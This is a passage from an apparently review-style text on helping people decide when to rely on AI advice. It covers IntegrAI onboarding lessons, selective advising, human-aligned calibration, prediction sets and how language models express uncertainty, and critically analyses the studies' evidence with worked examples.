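$$G(N,\hat R,R_0)=\sum_{i\in N}\Big[\ell\big(y_i,H_{R_0}(x_i,a_i)\big)-\ell\big(y_i,H_{\hat R}(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

R_0 is the old habit and R̂ is the new rule. H with either one as a subscript is the decision a person following it would make, and y_i is the right answer.

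The person in the 1,000-case example who follows the AI on 90% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases makes 160 errors on type B, and would make 100 by always ignoring the AI there. On type A, the same person makes 35 errors and would make 25 by always following the AI. The first lesson should be about type B, because it could prevent 60 errors, compared with 10 for a lesson about type A. For someone who always ignores the AI, a lesson about type A could prevent 100 errors, while a lesson about type B would prevent none.

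The algorithm also limits what counts as a region. It must contain enough cases to be worth learning, but not nearly all of them. A minimum share of its cases must call for the same choice, and its gain must exceed a set amount. In one test, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to hold between 1% and 20% of the cases, with 80% of them calling for the same choice.

To find a region, the algorithm replaces the sharp boundary with a soft one, so that the gain changes smoothly as the centre moves. It adjusts the centre, radius and weights step by step to raise the gain, with penalties for breaking the limits on size and consistency. It does this once for "use the AI" and once for "ignore the AI", and keeps the better result. It then recalculates the gains as if people had learned that rule, and looks for another region. As in the 2021 method, a vote decides which rule applies where regions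 overlap, and the person keeps their old habit outside all regions.

In tests with mostly simulated people, following ten of these rules on the traffic-light images gave an error rate of 17.8%, compared with about 19% for rules from three other methods. On two text tasks, ordinary clustering did as well or slightly better. Mozannar and colleagues also planted regions in which the AI or the person was unusually good or bad, then checked whether the algorithm recovered them. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, IntegrAI scored 0.02 on the traffic-light images, 0.07 on everyday photos and 0.17 on exam questions. The other methods scored similarly. IntegrAI's regions may reduce errors, but developers can't rely on them to find where the AI is weak.

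### Describing a region

People can't memorise a region as a list of numbers, so a language model describes it in words. IntegrAI gives the model captions for 15 random cases inside the region and five outside, and prompts it to write a short summary that distinguishes the two groups. It then looks for two counterexamples: the case outside the region that best matches the summary, and the case inside that matches it least. It adds both to the examples and prompts the model for a new summary.

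Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a region of highways at night with no cars. The first description was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". It didn't mention that there were no cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The search then found a busy city street at night, which was outside the region but fitted the description fairly well. It also found a caption from inside the region that mentioned only a highway on a clear night. The second description contrasted clear highways with busy city streets. The third was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions", which is much closer, although an uncongested highway can still have cars on it.

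The evidence that counterexamples help is weak. In one test, the language model described sets of photos, each sharing one object. It described a set of apple photos as "fruit" without counterexamples from outside the set, and as "apple" with them. But across 73 objects, the descriptions' average similarity in meaning to the right word was 65.1 out of 100 without counterexamples, 67.0 with them and 68.0 after ten rounds of correction. The standard errors were about three points, so chance could explain these differences.

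### The lessons

Onboarding starts with a few practice cases and a "human-AI card". The card lists the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data, and the accuracy of both the AI and people, overall and on subgroups. The card for the traffic-light task gave subgroup figures only for the AI. Three of its six subgroups depended on how many traffic lights were in the image, so a person trying to work out whether there is a traffic light can't use them.

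The person then takes one lesson for each region. They answer a case from the region, with the AI's answer available, and learn whether they and the AI were right. Next they see a description of the region, the recommendation, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and a gallery of further examples. After the last lesson, they repeat the ones they got wrong.

IntegrAI can also give recommendations during real use. If a new case falls into a region, the screen shows that region's description and recommendation next to the AI's answer, so the person doesn't have to remember the rule.

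### The two experiments

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on blurred traffic-light images and on multiple-choice exam questions, where the advisor was GPT-3.5-turbo. Both AI systems are now old. In the traffic-light experiment, each condition had 50 online workers, who judged 20 images. Everyone saw the human-AI card, including people who got no lessons. These are the accuracies:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
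|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after baseline lessons | 80.4% | not tested |
| Lessons plus recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

In the traffic light task, people who took the lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. They were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, which suggests complementarity, but the paper reports no test of those two differences.

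It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. The baseline lessons used regions from another method and included practice and feedback but no descriptions or recommendations. People who took them scored 80.4%, a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 5.4 for IntegrAI's lessons. Mozannar and colleagues note that the baseline gain wasn't significant and conclude that IntegrAI's effect isn't just due to familiarity with the task. But they report no direct test between the two kinds of lesson. The difference is 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may have taught people to read blurred images rather than to judge the AI. Checking this would require testing people without the AI after the lessons.

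Other evidence also suggests that feedback matters. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed a meta-analysis that had found no complementarity on average. Experiments that gave people AI explanations and feedback tended to show complementarity, while in those that gave explanations without feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. This is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

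Adding recommendations to the lessons didn't improve accuracy. After the lessons, people pressed "Use AI" on 25.5% of traffic-light images without recommendations and 66.5% with them, but their accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.9%, close to the AI's own. On exam questions, people who got recommendations but no lessons scored 5.2 points lower than people who got neither, and took six seconds longer per question. The difference in scores wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.101), but it doesn't support showing people the rules without the lessons.

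### Why the exam lessons had no effect

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, and its one-sentence explanation of each answer sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to doubt it.

The gap in accuracy could explain the result, since lessons about exceptions help little if the AI is better in almost every subject. But a 20-point average gap doesn't prove that it was, because Mozannar and colleagues deliberately included five subjects in which the AI did much worse than usual. Comparing people's accuracy with the AI's in each subject would show whether it was better in almost all of them. The second reason is also plausible, but testing it would require a group that saw the AI's answers without the explanations.

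Stringham and colleagues propose a different reason, that IntegrAI's descriptions were poor. They had another language model rate how well generated descriptions matched subjects in which GPT-3.5-turbo was known to be weak, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI's descriptions averaged 2.40 on maths subjects and 2.67 on health subjects. Descriptions from GPT-4o, which was given all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored 4.47 and 3.50.

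This doesn't fit the user studies very well. In the exam experiment, IntegrAI had the subject of every question, and most of its descriptions were clear, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience". The traffic-light descriptions were much worse. One was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which covers most road photos. Seven of the ten mentioned traffic lights, although the person's task was to decide whether a photo contained any. Yet accuracy improved on traffic lights and not on the exam, the opposite of what one would expect if description quality had been decisive.

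Stringham and colleagues' other, more convincing suggestion is that somebody may learn that the AI is bad at statistics but be no better at it themselves. Their accuracy then won't improve, even though the lesson worked. This would explain why people in the team's own small study got better at anticipating the AI's errors after seeing the same descriptions. It is also close to Mozannar and colleagues' point about the gap. A person in this position needs a third option, such as looking the answer up or asking a colleague, which the exam experiment didn't offer.

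### Rules from other sources

Developers can test an AI and then write descriptions of its behavior by hand. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 online workers, who classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. The AI was a mock-up that was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of cases in one weak group and 20% in another. Some participants saw a warning on cases from those groups, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

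People with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people without the AI on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, 95% CI) and birds (by 0 to 16 points). The difference wasn't significant on satellite images, which people alone already got right about 90% of the time. But people with the AI and the warnings weren't significantly more accurate overall than people with the AI and no warnings, so it's uncertain whether the warnings themselves helped. The clearest evidence that they did is that people identified two similar kinds of woodpecker better with the AI and a warning than with the AI alone.

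On hotel reviews, the warnings made no detectable difference to the reviews they appeared on. In a task with two possible answers, a warning that the AI is right 20% of the time is very useful, because choosing the other answer would be right 80% of the time. Evidently people didn't do this consistently, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI. A rule should therefore include what to do as well as how accurate the AI is. Cabrera and colleagues also think that pointing out where the AI was weak made people more willing to rely on it elsewhere.

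People can also write rules themselves before the system goes live. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to do this for a model that detects abusive comments. Each rule was a keyword, and the system would report a comment if it contained the keyword and the model classified it as abusive. People decide in advance when to rely on the model and software applies their rules, so nobody has to remember a rule or make thousands of separate decisions.

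Lai and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported comments that were abusive. The workers' rules gave higher precision than the model alone on both Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and Reddit comments, which didn't. On Wikipedia, the workers' rules also beat keyword rules that ignored the model, but on Reddit the model was too weak for them to do so. Showing workers the words that most influenced the model sped up the work, but on Reddit it led to slightly worse sets of rules. One likely reason is that the list included a swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments.

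The comparison with the model alone somewhat favors the rules, because the system took no action on comments the rules didn't cover. Choosing easy comments raises precision, but a moderator still has to deal with the rest. The method suits work where missing some cases is acceptable.

Guidelines can also come from domain experts. These need no data on past decisions, and an expert can warn about rare, dangerous cases that a small dataset may not contain. Experts also know what users need to be told. In a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues, which influenced the human-AI card, 21 pathologists explained what they would want to know about an AI before working with it. However, Cabrera and colleagues note that people often expect AI systems to behave like humans, which makes it hard to predict where the systems fail. An expert may therefore warn about cases that are hard for doctors but easy for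 the AI. A developer can check for this by calculating the gain from each guideline on past cases, just as for a learned rule.

### How learned rules fail

A rule can be wrong because too few cases support it. In the traffic-light experiment, IntegrAI's data included people's answers and reliance decisions for only 400 images. Mozannar and colleagues trained software on these to predict what people would have done with thousands of other images, then searched for regions in the enlarged dataset. The predictions added no new information about people. If ten regions divided the 400 images equally, each would have only 40, too few to measure anyone's accuracy precisely.

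Searching for the largest gain makes this worse, because it favours regions where the measured gain is large by chance. Suppose there are 100 separate regions with 40 cases each, and the person and the AI are both right 75% of the time in every region, with independent errors. In the region where the AI looks best compared with the person, it will typically seem about 24 percentage points more accurate. A developer should therefore measure each region's gain again on fresh cases before teaching it.

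A region can also be real but hard to put into words, because IntegrAI finds its regions first and describes them afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues suggest searching for the region and its description together, and keeping only regions that people can understand. When two overlapping regions give opposite advice about a case, the software can count votes, but a person who remembers both rules has no way to choose between them.

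Rules also go out of date when the model changes. According to Cabrera and colleagues, developers said in interviews that fixing one problem often made a model fail somewhere else, so an update can make a rule wrong even for cases the update wasn't meant to affect. Cabrera and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis for each new model and giving users updated descriptions. With IntegrAI, updating the rules also requires new data on how people rely on the AI. Users then have to unlearn the old rules and learn the new ones.

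For general-purpose language models, there may not be enough errors in any describable region to make lessons worthwhile. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for a group of cases:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{the AI's errors in the group}}{\text{all of the AI's errors}},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

They looked for school maths skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A person who learned to avoid GPT-4o on that skill would still face almost 89% of its errors, and at least four of the five skills taught for GPT-3.5-turbo would not meet the threshold for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and there may be other groups of problems that the skill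 labels don't capture. The measures also ignore how accurate the person is on the same problems.

More recent work finds stronger patterns in narrower tasks. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three of 20 simple text filters caught 51.7% of a small model's errors in a specialised format for compiler code. One of them, which searched for three nonexistent commands, caught 35% of the errors. All 20 together missed about a quarter. But software can block the errors that such filters catch, so there is little reason to teach people to spot them.

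*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues more generally that language models' errors fall into a small set of recurring types, each with its own remedy, though this conclusion depends on the paper's modelling assumptions. Its evidence also shows which errors remain after a remedy. When a model could hand its calculations to a program, its score on a set of maths word problems rose from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem. Running a model's code helped it fix syntax errors but not errors of logic. If developers keep fixing the errors that are easiest to describe, those left for users to learn about will be harder to put into a rule.

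## Choosing when to advise and what to show

Lessons and rules are meant to change how users act on the AI's advice. A designer can instead change only when the advice appears and what appears next to it. Users then have no rule to remember, but the designer still needs data on where users and the AI make mistakes.

### Advising only when it should help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice only when the advice is likely to improve the person's answer. The task, taken from American courts, is to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial will commit another crime or miss the court date. The person gives a first estimate, and a risk-assessment algorithm makes its own. A second model, the advising policy, then decides whether to show the algorithm's estimate. The person can revise the first estimate only if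 the algorithm's estimate is shown.

Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They labelled a case "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what the defendant went on to do, as it was in a third of the cases. The policy learned to predict this label from the case and the two estimates.

They then randomly assigned 1,096 online workers to five groups, and each worker judged 50 defendants. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

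| When the advice appeared | Right choice of whether to advise | Score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| Always, after the first estimate | 42.0% | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when the algorithm was closer to the outcome | 100% | 0.825 | 72.3% |

People with the learned policy did significantly better than people who always got advice, although they saw advice in only 37% of cases. They still scored below the algorithm alone, at about 0.80. The scores are also less impressive than the ranking, because about 30% to 33% of the defendants in the data violated their release terms, so answering "30%" every time would score about 0.78 or 0.79. Noti and Chen report a second measure, 1 minus the plain error, on which the learned-policy group beat the algorithm, but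 answering "0%" every time would beat every group on that measure.

The last row of the table isn't a realistic target. If a person estimates a 50% risk and the algorithm estimates 30%, the algorithm is closer to the outcome only if the defendant complied. A policy that shows advice only when the algorithm is closer therefore reveals the outcome. No real policy could do this, because the outcome isn't known when the advice is given.

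The training labels have a related flaw. Suppose 30% of defendants of a certain kind violate their terms, and the algorithm estimates 30% while the person estimates 10%. The algorithm's estimate is better, but the person's is closer to the outcome in the 70% of cases where the defendant complies. Most of the labels therefore favor the person, and a policy trained on them learns not to show the algorithm's advice. This may help explain why people advised under the learned policy wrongly rated fewer compliant defendants as high-risk than people who were always advised (23% against 38%), but missed more violators (51% against 42%).

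The experiment also produced some evidence that frequent advice loses its effect. In the random group, the amount of advice varied by chance, and workers who got less of it followed it more often (a correlation of −0.23). Selective advice also preserved workers' useful tendency to give some cases a risk of zero. Without advice, they did this in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave zero, and workers who always saw its estimates rarely did either. Workers advised under the learned policy still gave zero in 11% of cases.

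The design may make selective advice look better than it is, because workers couldn't revise an estimate when no advice appeared. Users of a real product might take silence as a sign that the AI agrees with them.

### Counting the cost of an interruption

Advice that is more accurate than the person can still be a waste of time if the person will reject it. The selective rule that Wolczynski and colleagues propose therefore includes an acceptance model of the kind described earlier. When the AI's answer ŷ contradicts the person's answer h, the loss from speaking is

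$$p\,V(y,\hat y)+(1-p)\,V(y,h)+\alpha$$

Here p is the chance that the person accepts the advice, V is the loss from a wrong decision, and α is the cost of the time spent on the contradiction. The advisor speaks only if this expected loss is below the expected loss from the person's own answer. For yes/no questions where any error costs 1, let q be the chance that the AI is right. Accepting the advice raises the chance of a right decision from 1 − q to q, so the rule becomes

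$$p\,(2q-1)>\alpha$$

If α is 0.1, ten contradictions are as bad as one wrong decision. An AI that is 80% likely to be right should then give advice if the person has more than a 17% chance of accepting it. An AI that is 55% likely to be right should stay silent even if the person would certainly accept its advice.

The value of q should be how often the AI is right *when the person disagrees*, but Wolczynski and colleagues estimate the right answer from the features of the case alone. In the 1,000-case example, the AI is right on 60% of type B cases but on only 27% of the type B cases where the two disagree. With q at 60% and an 80% chance of acceptance, the AI would give advice in those disagreements under the rule, and most of that advice would be wrong.

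Wolczynski and colleagues tested the rule on simulated experts. In one setting, the expert diagnosed heart disease with 83% accuracy and a conventional model with 78%. Showing that model's advice every time made the results worse, even when contradicting the expert carried no penalty. The selective advisor either improved the results or avoided the loss. However, it had also learned to give different advice than the conventional model did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of withholding advice.

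### Staying silent to keep the person's attention

In driving or a game, each decision affects the next, so the advisor has to plan ahead. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds two things to a standard planning problem to model this. The first is an adherence level θ(s, a), the probability that the person follows advice to take action a in situation s. The second is an option to give no advice, in which case the person acts as usual. The advisor learns θ by observing whether people follow its advice.

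To discourage constant advice, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty β from the reward each time the advisor speaks:

$$r_\beta(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{the advisor speaks}\}$$

The best advisor then provably speaks only where good advice from that point on is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. A designer who finds β hard to choose can instead limit the number of pieces of advice.

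They tested this in a simplified version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls. One simulated player went for stars and the other avoided walls. With β at 0.3, the advisor spoke to the star-collector mainly where there were walls, and to the wall-avoider mainly where there were stars. Both players followed most advice with a probability of 90%, however often the advisor spoke. The model therefore cannot represent a person who gets tired of advice, and β is a rough substitute for that fatigue.

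Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model how people tire of redundant advice. A person's engagement, θ, is the chance that they follow the next piece of advice, and η sets how much each piece of advice changes it. If the person would have been right without the advice, θ falls to θ(1 − η). If the advice corrects a mistake, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η. If the AI gives no advice and the person is right, θ stays the same.

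Here is an invented example with θ = 0.8 and η = 0.3. The person faces an easy case, which they will certainly get right, and then a hard one, which they have a 30% chance of getting right alone. The AI is always right. The expected number of right answers is

$$\text{advice on both: }\;1+(0.56+0.44\times 0.3)=1.69$$

$$\text{silence, then advice: }\;1+(0.80+0.20\times 0.3)=1.86$$

The redundant advice on the easy case cuts engagement from 0.8 to 0.56, so the person is more likely to ignore the advice they need. Staying silent on the easy case can be better even when advice there would have been useful. If the person had a 5% chance of getting the easy case wrong, staying silent on it and then advising on the other case would still give 1.81 right answers on average, compared with 1.69 for advising on both.

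Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions that alternated between familiar cases, which the person always got right, and unfamiliar ones, which the person got right 30% of the time. Accuracy was 91% with an advisor that planned when to stay silent, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. In simulations with other settings, the advantage over constant advice was usually smaller, at about three points with the default values. It disappeared when the person got only 80% of familiar cases right, because advice on those cases was then worth giving.

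This approach doesn't require choosing a penalty for advice, since the reward counts only right decisions and too much advice lowers the reward only if it leads to errors later. But the model assumes that the AI is never wrong, so more engagement always helps. With a fallible AI, an engaged person would also follow more bad advice. Steyvers and Mayer didn't test the model on people. Results from Noti and Chen's random group offer some support, but they link acceptance to how often advice appeared, not to whether the advice was redundant.

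### Why calibrated confidence isn't enough

When the AI does give advice, the usual recommendation is to show a calibrated confidence with each answer. Peng and colleagues' theorem showed that no fixed rule for combining two calibrated forecasts is safe in every setting. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, find a problem even when people have had time to learn how their own confidence and the AI's behave in their setting.

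Let h be the person's confidence that the answer is yes, before they see the advice, and b the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person who says yes at one pair of confidences would also say yes if either were higher. They prove that in some settings every such person falls short of the best policy, although the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's higher confidence does go with more yeses. Here is an invented example with 600 patients, in which a doctor has to say whether each one has a disease:

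| AI's chance of disease | Doctor | Patients | Of whom have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Less sure | 100 | 60 |
| 40% | More sure | 100 | 20 |
| 85% | Less sure | 100 | 70 |
| 85% | More sure | 300 | 270 |

The AI is calibrated, since the disease is present in 80 of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of having it, and in 340 of the 400 it gives an 85% chance. The doctor's confidence is also informative. When the doctor is less sure that patients have the disease, 65% of them do, compared with 72.5% when the doctor is more sure. The best policy is right on 80% of patients, but when the AI's confidence is 40%, it requires the doctor to say yes when less sure and no when more sure. A doctor who won't reverse their answers like this can do no better than follow the AI, which is right on 76.7%.

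The problem goes away if the AI's confidence is *aligned* with the person's. This means that whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

$$P(Y=1\mid h,b)\;\le\;P(Y=1\mid h',b')$$

Perfect alignment requires that if the person and the AI are both at least as confident of a yes in one group of cases as in another, the first group turns out yes at least as often. The first two rows of the table violate this condition by 40 percentage points. When alignment is perfect, some policy that a rational person would accept is also the best policy.

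A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would replace 40% with 60% or 20%, and 85% with 70% or 90%, depending on how sure the doctor was. Saying yes above 50% would then give the full 80%. But the doctor has to report their confidence first, and the number shown already takes it into account, so a doctor who adjusts that number for their own opinion would be counting the opinion twice.

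### Testing alignment

In the same paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked at data on 471 people who had each done one of four tasks with an AI's help. People with the AI outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. This is weak evidence, because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. To vary alignment, the researchers skewed which cards people saw but kept the AI's confidence the same. When their first guess was poor, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least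 15 percentage points more often.

That result came from changing what people knew, which a designer usually can't do. The experiment also tested recalibrating the AI for the worst-aligned group, a remedy available to designers. This cut the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best guess only about two percentage points more often, and the evidence for that gain was weak in games where the first guess was poor. More calibration data might produce a larger effect, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect, but so far the practical benefit is small.

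Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn. The best achievable score hardly differed between the groups in the card game, so it can't account for the 15 points. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study a learner who finds out the right answer after every decision. Without alignment, the learner may have to work out the best choice for every pair of confidences. If the person has four levels and the AI has 100, that means 400 separate choices. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. The total loss from learning over T decisions can grow in proportion to

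$$\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\,|\mathcal B|\,T}$$

without alignment, where |H| and |B| are the numbers of levels. With alignment it grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\,T\log T}$$

The algorithm that achieves this also did well on data from two experiments where alignment was imperfect. However, people may not learn the way the algorithm does.

These methods also assume that the advice doesn't change the person's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) notes that earlier research on human-AI decisions hadn't explored whether the AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves. If it does, a recalibration based on their earlier confidence will gradually go out of date.

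### A short list instead of one answer

When a question has many possible answers, the AI can show a prediction set, a short list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. To build one, a designer takes past cases that the AI wasn't trained on, notes the probability the AI gave to the right answer in each, and finds a cut-off that 95% of those probabilities reach. For a new case, the list contains every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. The 95% rate is an average across cases, so the list can miss the right answer more often on hard ones. The rate is guaranteed only while new cases resemble the past ones.

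*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed making people choose from the AI's list of likely answers, so that they don't need to know when to trust the AI. The designer has to balance the length of the list against the risk of leaving out the right answer. Suppose a long list contains the right answer 99% of the time, and people pick it out 75% of the time when it is there. They are then right in 74% of cases. If a shorter list contains the right answer 95% of the time and people pick it out 85% of the time when it is there, they are right in 81% of cases. For a very short list, with rates of 80% and 97%, the figure is 78%. Straitouri and colleagues developed a way to search for the best cut-off, but they evaluated the system with simulated experts.

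Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, followed this with an experiment on 2,751 people. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could also give an answer that wasn't on it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that people who could answer freely rarely gave the right answer when the list lacked it, and more often made a mistake when the list included it. Some of those mistakes may have been wrong choices from the list, which a restriction wouldn't prevent, so overall accuracy is better evidence of the restriction's effect than this count.

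*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) also reports evidence that people can use such lists well. But the stronger design takes away the person's freedom to ignore the AI. For high-risk uses, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would probably require letting people choose an answer outside the list, and people with that option did worse.

### Explanations

An explanation can help if it makes the answer easier to check. For the earlier question about cancelling a contract, quoting the relevant clause does this, but a fluent argument that the contract allows cancellation doesn't.

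Much of the evidence concerns such fluent arguments. *Adjust for Trust* cites several studies in which written explanations supporting the AI's answer led people to over-rely on it, because they believed plausible explanations without examining them closely. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice, but no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

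*Adjust for Trust* proposes showing explanations only when a person's trust is low, since they are then at risk of rejecting good advice and may read the explanation more critically. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes helping people understand how reliable the system is from getting them to consider the evidence themselves. A person can use evidence to find the right answer even when the AI's answer is wrong.

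### How language models should express uncertainty

A language model can state its confidence as a number or in words such as "probably" and "I'm not certain". Models are often overconfident, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely on them too much as a result. Training can add to the problem because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that sound certain.

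Adding more hedges isn't enough to fix this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. If a model that is right 80% of the time adds "I'm not certain" to every answer, the hedge doesn't show readers which fifth of the answers is wrong. A hedge helps only if it appears mainly on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

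Even then, knowing which answers are doubtful doesn't help people who can't answer better themselves, as may have happened with IntegrAI's exam lessons. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports a case in which showing people the AI's uncertainty didn't improve their decisions, because they also struggled where the AI had low confidence.

The best wording for uncertainty is less clear. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should partly imitate the way people express doubt, because readers already know how to interpret it. But natural wording does not necessarily lead people to rely on a model appropriately. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites one study in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, and another that linked humanlike behaviour to greater reliance. Designers should therefore test a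 phrase by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers that contain it. People's experience with the model may also matter more than the wording. In a study by Rechkemmer and Yin, stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

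## Training the advisor for the person who will use it

Choosing when to advise and what to show does not change the AI's answers. A developer can also train the AI to suit the way people will use it, since a less accurate model can be the better advisor, as an earlier example showed.

Suppose a developer could replace the AI in the 1,000-case example, which is right on 95% of type A cases and 60% of type B, with a specialist that is right on 99% of type A and 50% of type B. The better choice depends on the person's reliance policy:

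| Reliance policy | Combined accuracy with the original AI | Combined accuracy with the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Follow it on type A only | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Follow it at random half the time | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Follow it on 90% of type A and 60% of type B | 80.5% | 79.3% |

If kind k makes up a share w_k of cases, and the person follows the AI on a share f_k of them, then

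$$\text{combined accuracy}=\sum_k w_k\big[f_k\,p^{AI}_k+(1-f_k)\,p^{H}_k\big]$$

where the two p's are the accuracies of the AI and the person on that kind. An extra point of AI accuracy on kind k is therefore worth w_k f_k points. If people follow the AI equally often on every kind, the most accurate model is the best one. The specialist gains four points on type A and loses ten on type B, so it is better only for someone who follows the AI at least two and a half times as often on type A as on type B.

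### A person who accepts or solves

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built this idea into training. In their model, the person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving costs an extra λ in effort and gives the right answer with probability a, whatever the case. The person takes the AI's confidence p at face value, so accepting has an expected payoff of (1 + β)p − β, and solving has one of (1 + β)a − β − λ. The person accepts when

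$$p\ \ge\ a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

In the main experiments a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the person accepts at 75% confidence or more, and solving always pays 0.5. Below 75%, it makes no difference whether the AI's answer is right. Bansal and colleagues therefore train the AI to maximise

$$\psi=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,p_y-\beta & \text{if the person accepts}\\ (1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{if the person solves}\end{cases}$$

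where p_y is the probability the AI gives to the right answer. The same approach works for people who go by the kind of case instead of the AI's confidence. For someone who follows the AI on type A only, the objective would depend only on type A, and training would favour the specialist.

This trade-off arises only when a model can't be accurate everywhere. Bansal and colleagues compared their objective with ordinary training on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, about loans, re-arrests and hospital deaths, using a linear model and a small neural network on each. ψ rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the actual payoff, counting 1 for each right decision and so on, fell in nine, including all eight on real data. The largest gain was on a synthetic dataset they had designed to illustrate the idea, where the linear model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3% while the payoff rose from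 0.593 to 0.654.

Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the known problem that improving a training objective doesn't always improve the measure people care about. The formula also seems to count the AI's uncertainty twice. Suppose a calibrated AI is 80% confident. Accepting its answers gives a payoff of 1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of 0.6, which beats the 0.5 from solving the case. But ψ is 0.6 when the AI is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. Training can therefore raise ψ by making the AI less confident, so that the person solves the case. On one of the loan datasets, the linear model became unsure about everything, which raised ψ from 0.487 to 0.5 but cut the actual payoff from 0.575 to 0.5.

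They also searched exhaustively for the linear model with the best actual payoff, using only two features of each dataset. On new data, the payoff rose by 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for re-arrests, and fell slightly on both loan datasets. The principle holds, as the specialist shows, but these experiments give little reason to expect large gains in practice. They also relied on a formula for when a person accepts advice and did not test real people.

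### Advice that people follow only sometimes

When one decision affects the next, even an AI that knows the best course of action may need to recommend something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows the advice with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what they did before the AI arrived:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

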